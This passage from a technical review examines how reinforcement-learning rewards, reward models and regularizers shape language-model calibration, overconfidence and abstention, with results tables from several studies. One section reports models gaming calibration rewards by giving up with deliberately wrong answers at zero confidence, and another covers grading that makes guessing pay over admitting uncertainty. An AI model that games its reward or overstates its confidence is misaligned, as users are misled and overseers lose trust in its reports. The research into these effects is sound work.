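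| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the synthetic data, GRPO moved every prediction to 1% or 99%. A model that does this has an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.24 when the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which matches the measured 0.239. A developer who watched accuracy alone would have missed this overconfidence, because accuracy here counts only whether the prediction fell on the right side of 50%.

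### The feedback loop

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half of the responses in a group predict 70% and half 90%. The correct prediction earns more on average (−0.61 against −0.76). The scores for predicting 90% are:

| | If the event happens | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.126 | −0.549 | −0.077 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the rare large losses outweigh the frequent small gains, and training makes the model less likely to predict 90%. The division makes the gains and losses equal in size, so only their frequency matters. Since the event happens more often than not, training then favours the higher prediction.

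For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate score for a prediction $c$ when the true chance is $p$:

$$\frac{p\,[r(c,1)-\mu_1]}{\sigma_1} + \frac{(1-p)\,[r(c,0)-\mu_0]}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $r(c,1)$ is the reward if the event happens and $r(c,0)$ the reward if it does not, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average reward and standard deviation in each case. Without the two standard deviations, this would be the true advantage. They change as the model's predictions change:

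| Predictions in the group | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_0$ | $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| 70% and 90% | 0.126 | 0.549 | 4.4 |
| 90% and 95% | 0.027 | 0.347 | 12.8 |

Overconfidence is penalized when the event does not happen, and dividing by $\sigma_0$ shrinks that penalty. As predictions rise, $\sigma_0$ grows relative to $\sigma_1$, so the penalty has less effect and predictions rise further. When the event is unlikely, the same feedback loop pushes predictions down towards 1%.

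This is the clearest case of an optimization setting that changes the uncertainty a model expresses. All the CRISPR runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which did not prevent the overconfidence. However, the size of the effect depends on when training stops. The GRPO run's validation reward began to fall early, and the researchers tested a late checkpoint to see where the predictions would settle. The checkpoint with the best validation reward would probably have shown a smaller error.

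The loop also occurs only when the reward depends on a stated probability. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that answers A with probability $q$ gets rewards with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ whether A or B is right, so this particular bias disappears. Overconfidence after ordinary training on mathematics therefore needs another explanation.

### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing pay

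If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never optimal under such grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. The vast majority of the ten influential evaluations it examines grade this way. Only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

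The incentive can favour the less reliable of two models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

Penalizing errors changes when a model should answer. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and abstaining scores zero, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

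Kalai and colleagues tested how such scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. These are the results on SimpleQA, without and with the safeguard:

| | Accuracy | Score with 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
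| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy and raises every model's penalized score, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it.

One proposal is to state the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it. All four models abstained more when the prompt contained a stricter rule, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each model scored below zero without the safeguard, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

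The experiment changed prompts and scoring, not training. The link to training is an argument that developers choose data, algorithms and checkpoints by these scores, and that reinforcement learning often uses the same grading as its reward. This explains why models rarely abstain, but it explains less about how sure they sound when they answer, because a right answer earns 1 point whether the model presents it as certain or as a guess.

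### Reward models and confident wording

Reward models trained on human preferences respond to how sure an answer sounds. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took pairs of better and worse responses from a standard test of reward models and added a line to each stating the response's confidence from 0 to 10. They then compared copies of the same response that differed only in this number, which was 7 to 10 in one and 0 to 3 in the other.

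ArmoRM, a reward model built for reinforcement learning, gave the higher score to the copy stating high confidence for 97% of the better responses and 87% of the worse ones. When the better response stated low confidence and the worse one stated high confidence, ArmoRM scored the better response higher in 41% of pairs, down from 92% without the confidence line.

They also tested a model trained with DPO, whose probabilities relative to its reference model can serve as a reward. It preferred the confident copy about 60% of the time for both kinds of response. The strength of the bias therefore varies widely, and the low confidence ratings may exaggerate it. A response that rates itself 1 out of 10 is unusual, and a reward model could give it a lower score for that reason as well as for the doubt it expresses.

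The same study compared two released models with the SFT versions they came from. On a multiple-choice test, the SFT versions stated a wide range of confidence levels, while the released models, trained with PPO or DPO, mostly stated high confidence. A biased reward would produce this shift, and a KL penalty would only slow it, as with the bias towards agreement.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One trains the reward model further on identical pairs, so that it prefers high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, this lowered ECE by 6.4 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. If $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence line, $\Delta$ is a running average of past scores and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the new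 reward is

$$\hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

A response that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 by stating 90% confidence, and one that scores 1 below average loses 0.8 by doing the same. Neither correction requires knowing the right answers, so both tie confidence to the reward model's score, which may not reflect correctness.

### Adding a Brier score to the reward

When the right answers are available, the reward can score the stated confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer and a confidence $c$, with the reward

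$$a - (c - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

If an answer is right with probability $p$, the model earns the highest average reward, $p^2$, by stating confidence $p$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, so in theory calibration does not reduce accuracy.

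They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model often lacked evidence. A separate run used mathematics. Each model also answered questions from sets it had not trained on:

| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on other question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
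| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

On the training tasks, RLCR was at most 0.9 points less accurate than training with the right-or-wrong reward. On other question sets, it was 2.3 points more accurate after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points less accurate after training on mathematics. Right-or-wrong training lowered ECE on the training tasks but raised it on the other sets, where accuracy improved much less.

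None of these runs used a KL penalty, and their version of GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation. So a KL penalty cannot explain why some of the models were calibrated, nor can the division explain why others were overconfident.

The comparison favours RLCR in one respect, because the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward never practised stating its confidence. The researchers obtained a number by adding a sentence that asked for one. A second network, trained to predict whether that model's answers were right, lowered ECE on HotpotQA to 0.07. Much of the information about whether an answer was right could therefore be recovered without changing the reward, though on other question sets this network's ECE was 0.24, slightly worse than RLCR's.

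RLCR's prompt also instructs the model to analyse its own uncertainty before it states its confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this instruction and the reward separately, and on HotpotQA the reward mattered far more. The instruction alone lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, the new reward without the analysis lowered it to 0.09, and the two together lowered it to 0.03. Few studies in this field compare two causes so directly.

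### When giving up earns more than trying

A calibration reward can fail badly if its two parts are out of proportion. A model can always give a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero, which is perfectly calibrated and costs almost nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards make this the better choice and trained Qwen2.5-3B with several of them. The table shows the best average reward for a sincere attempt with a 40% chance of being right, followed by the accuracy after training on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs:

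| Reward | Sincere attempt | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.16 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | −0.08 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | −0.27 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | −0.24 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Giving up earns about 0, which is more than a sincere attempt earns on average in the last three rows. With twice the Brier score, giving up is better whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With the log score, the threshold is about 65%. Accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, as the theory predicts. In some responses, the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

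The incentive did not always have an effect. Doubling the Brier score made almost no difference on one mathematics dataset but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. Even a reward that should not favour giving up lowered accuracy on the second dataset's easy questions from 53% to 33%.

Tan and colleagues also show that, before training has converged, proper rewards can differ in whether they favor overconfidence or underconfidence. Suppose the right confidence is 70%. The ordinary Brier score gives 90% and 50% the same penalty, 0.04. Another proper reward they tested gives 90% a penalty of 0.130 and 50% a penalty of 0.047, so a model that has not yet found the right number does better by erring low. Across three small models, rewards with heavier penalties for overconfidence generally left less of it than rewards with heavier penalties for underconfidence. Rewarding correctness alone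 left the most overconfidence, again in runs without the division by the standard deviation.

A further comparison, in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found much smaller gains from RLCR. The paper trained three models on HotpotQA and averaged ECE over HotpotQA and three other datasets. Its own method, CSR, does not have the model state its confidence. CSR rewards correct responses for agreeing with the rest of their group and incorrect ones for disagreeing, then measures confidence by semantic entropy.

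| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.173 | 0.259 | 0.201 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.186 | 0.258 | 0.206 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.184 |
| CSR | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.130 |

The RLCR row uses stated confidence and the other rows use semantic entropy, so the differences between RLCR and the others reflect both the reward and the measure. The paper also tested Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method that applies a log score to stated confidence. Training with this method lowered Mistral's average ECE to 0.133, but accuracy on one set of open questions fell from 42% to 19%.

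### What the fine-tuning examples contribute

Fine-tuning on examples that contain hedges should make a model hedge more often, but there are fewer direct tests of this than of rewards. Damani and colleagues came closest in their mathematics experiment. They found that RLCR's analyses of uncertainty were generic and rarely referred to particular steps of a solution, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 500 examples before reinforcement learning. For these examples, another model, DeepSeek-R1, analyzed the possible weaknesses in each solution without giving a confidence number.

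After the same reinforcement learning, the copy's ECE on mathematics was 0.08 instead of 0.10, and its AUROC was 0.78 instead of 0.67. On other question sets, ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of specific doubt can improve how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but here it lowered accuracy much more than the reward itself did. The researchers did not count hedges.

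The content of the examples matters as well as their tone. In their earlier preprint, Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning a model on facts new to it could first reduce hallucination and later increase it.

Adding more abstentions to the training text would not be enough, because a model can learn how often to abstain without learning when. Suppose the text correctly answers a random 60% of questions about birthdays and declines the rest. For a person whose birthday it has never seen, a calibrated base model would decline 40% of the time and make up a date 60% of the time. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues on one-off facts allows for such abstentions and still gives a lower limit on errors. Examples of doubt help more when they cover the questions that the particular model gets wrong, as in the method that teaches a model to write "I'm not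 sure" where its own confidence was low.

Preference data can also have a large effect. Blank and colleagues made Olmo 3 far less likely to back down in response to an objection by swapping the preferred and rejected responses.

### Why the effects cannot simply be ranked

Some of the largest reported changes in calibration are:

| Change in training | How confidence was measured | ECE |
|---|---|---|
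| Removing GRPO's division (Qwen3-4B) | Stated chance of an outcome | 0.292 → 0.036 |
| Adding a Brier score to the reward (Qwen2.5-7B) | Stated confidence | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Replacing Alpaca with OpenHermes in SFT (Llama-3-8B) | Probabilities of answer letters | 0.113 → 0.038 |
| Adding label smoothing to SFT on Alpaca (Llama-3-8B) | Probabilities of answer letters | 0.113 → 0.073 |

These results don't show that the reward matters eight times as much as label smoothing. The Llama model started with an error of 0.113, so no change could have lowered it by 0.34. The measures also differ, and a regularizer that acts on token probabilities may not change the confidence numbers a model states.

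The last two rows are comparable because they come from the same model and test. For Llama-3-8B, the choice of SFT dataset changed the error by up to 0.075, and label smoothing changed it by at most 0.040. For Gemma-2-2B in the same study, smoothing had the larger effect. It lowered the error by between 0.22 and 0.34, while the three datasets gave errors within about 0.01 of each other.

How much a regularizer appears to matter also depends on the range of settings tested. Most studies of β vary it over a limited range, whereas removing a division or adding a term to the reward is an all-or-nothing change. *The Alignment Paradox* found that a fourfold change in DPO's β moved ECE by only 0.019, but did not show what a hundredfold change would do.

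### How a regularizer and a reward interact

A regularizer's effect can depend entirely on the reward it accompanies. Suppose a model always answers A, which is right 70% of the time, and the reference model states 90% confidence in four responses out of five and 70% in the fifth. A reward for correctness alone pays the same for both numbers. The Brier score averages −0.25 for stating 90% and −0.21 for stating 70%. By the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, the model states the accurate 70% this often:

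| β | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 93% |

Under the first reward, the KL penalty preserves the reference model's habits at any strength, while a strong penalty keeps the second reward from correcting them. A developer who adds a calibration reward to a recipe with a fairly strong KL penalty could therefore see little improvement and wrongly blame the reward.

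An entropy bonus interacts with a reward for abstaining in a similar way. With a bonus of τ = 0.1 and no reward for "I don't know", a model choosing between two equally likely answers would abstain 0.3% of the time. Paying 0.75 for abstaining makes it worthwhile whenever the better answer is less than 75% likely to be right. The optimal rates of abstention are then:

| Chance that the better answer is right | No bonus | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.472 |
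|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 62% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 18% | 38% |

The reward determines when abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering, and the bonus makes the model's shift from answering to abstaining more gradual. At τ = 0.472, the model treats easy and hard questions almost the same.

A regularizer can also depend on whether a response is correct. *C²GSPG* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2025) defines a response's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities and adds a cross-entropy term that pulls this confidence towards the response's reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, the term never opposes the main objective, because both raise the probability of right responses and lower that of wrong ones.

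With graded rewards, the main objective and the regularizer can conflict. Suppose a response earns 0.6, the group's average is 0.4 and the model's confidence in the response is 0.9. The main objective raises the response's probability because 0.6 is above the average, while the regularizer lowers it because 0.9 is above 0.6. This happens whenever the reward lies between the average and the confidence. Liu and colleagues rescale the rewards and limit the regularizer's weight to reduce such conflicts. A developer who moves from right-or-wrong grading to partial credit may therefore have to adjust a regularizer that previously needed no adjustment.
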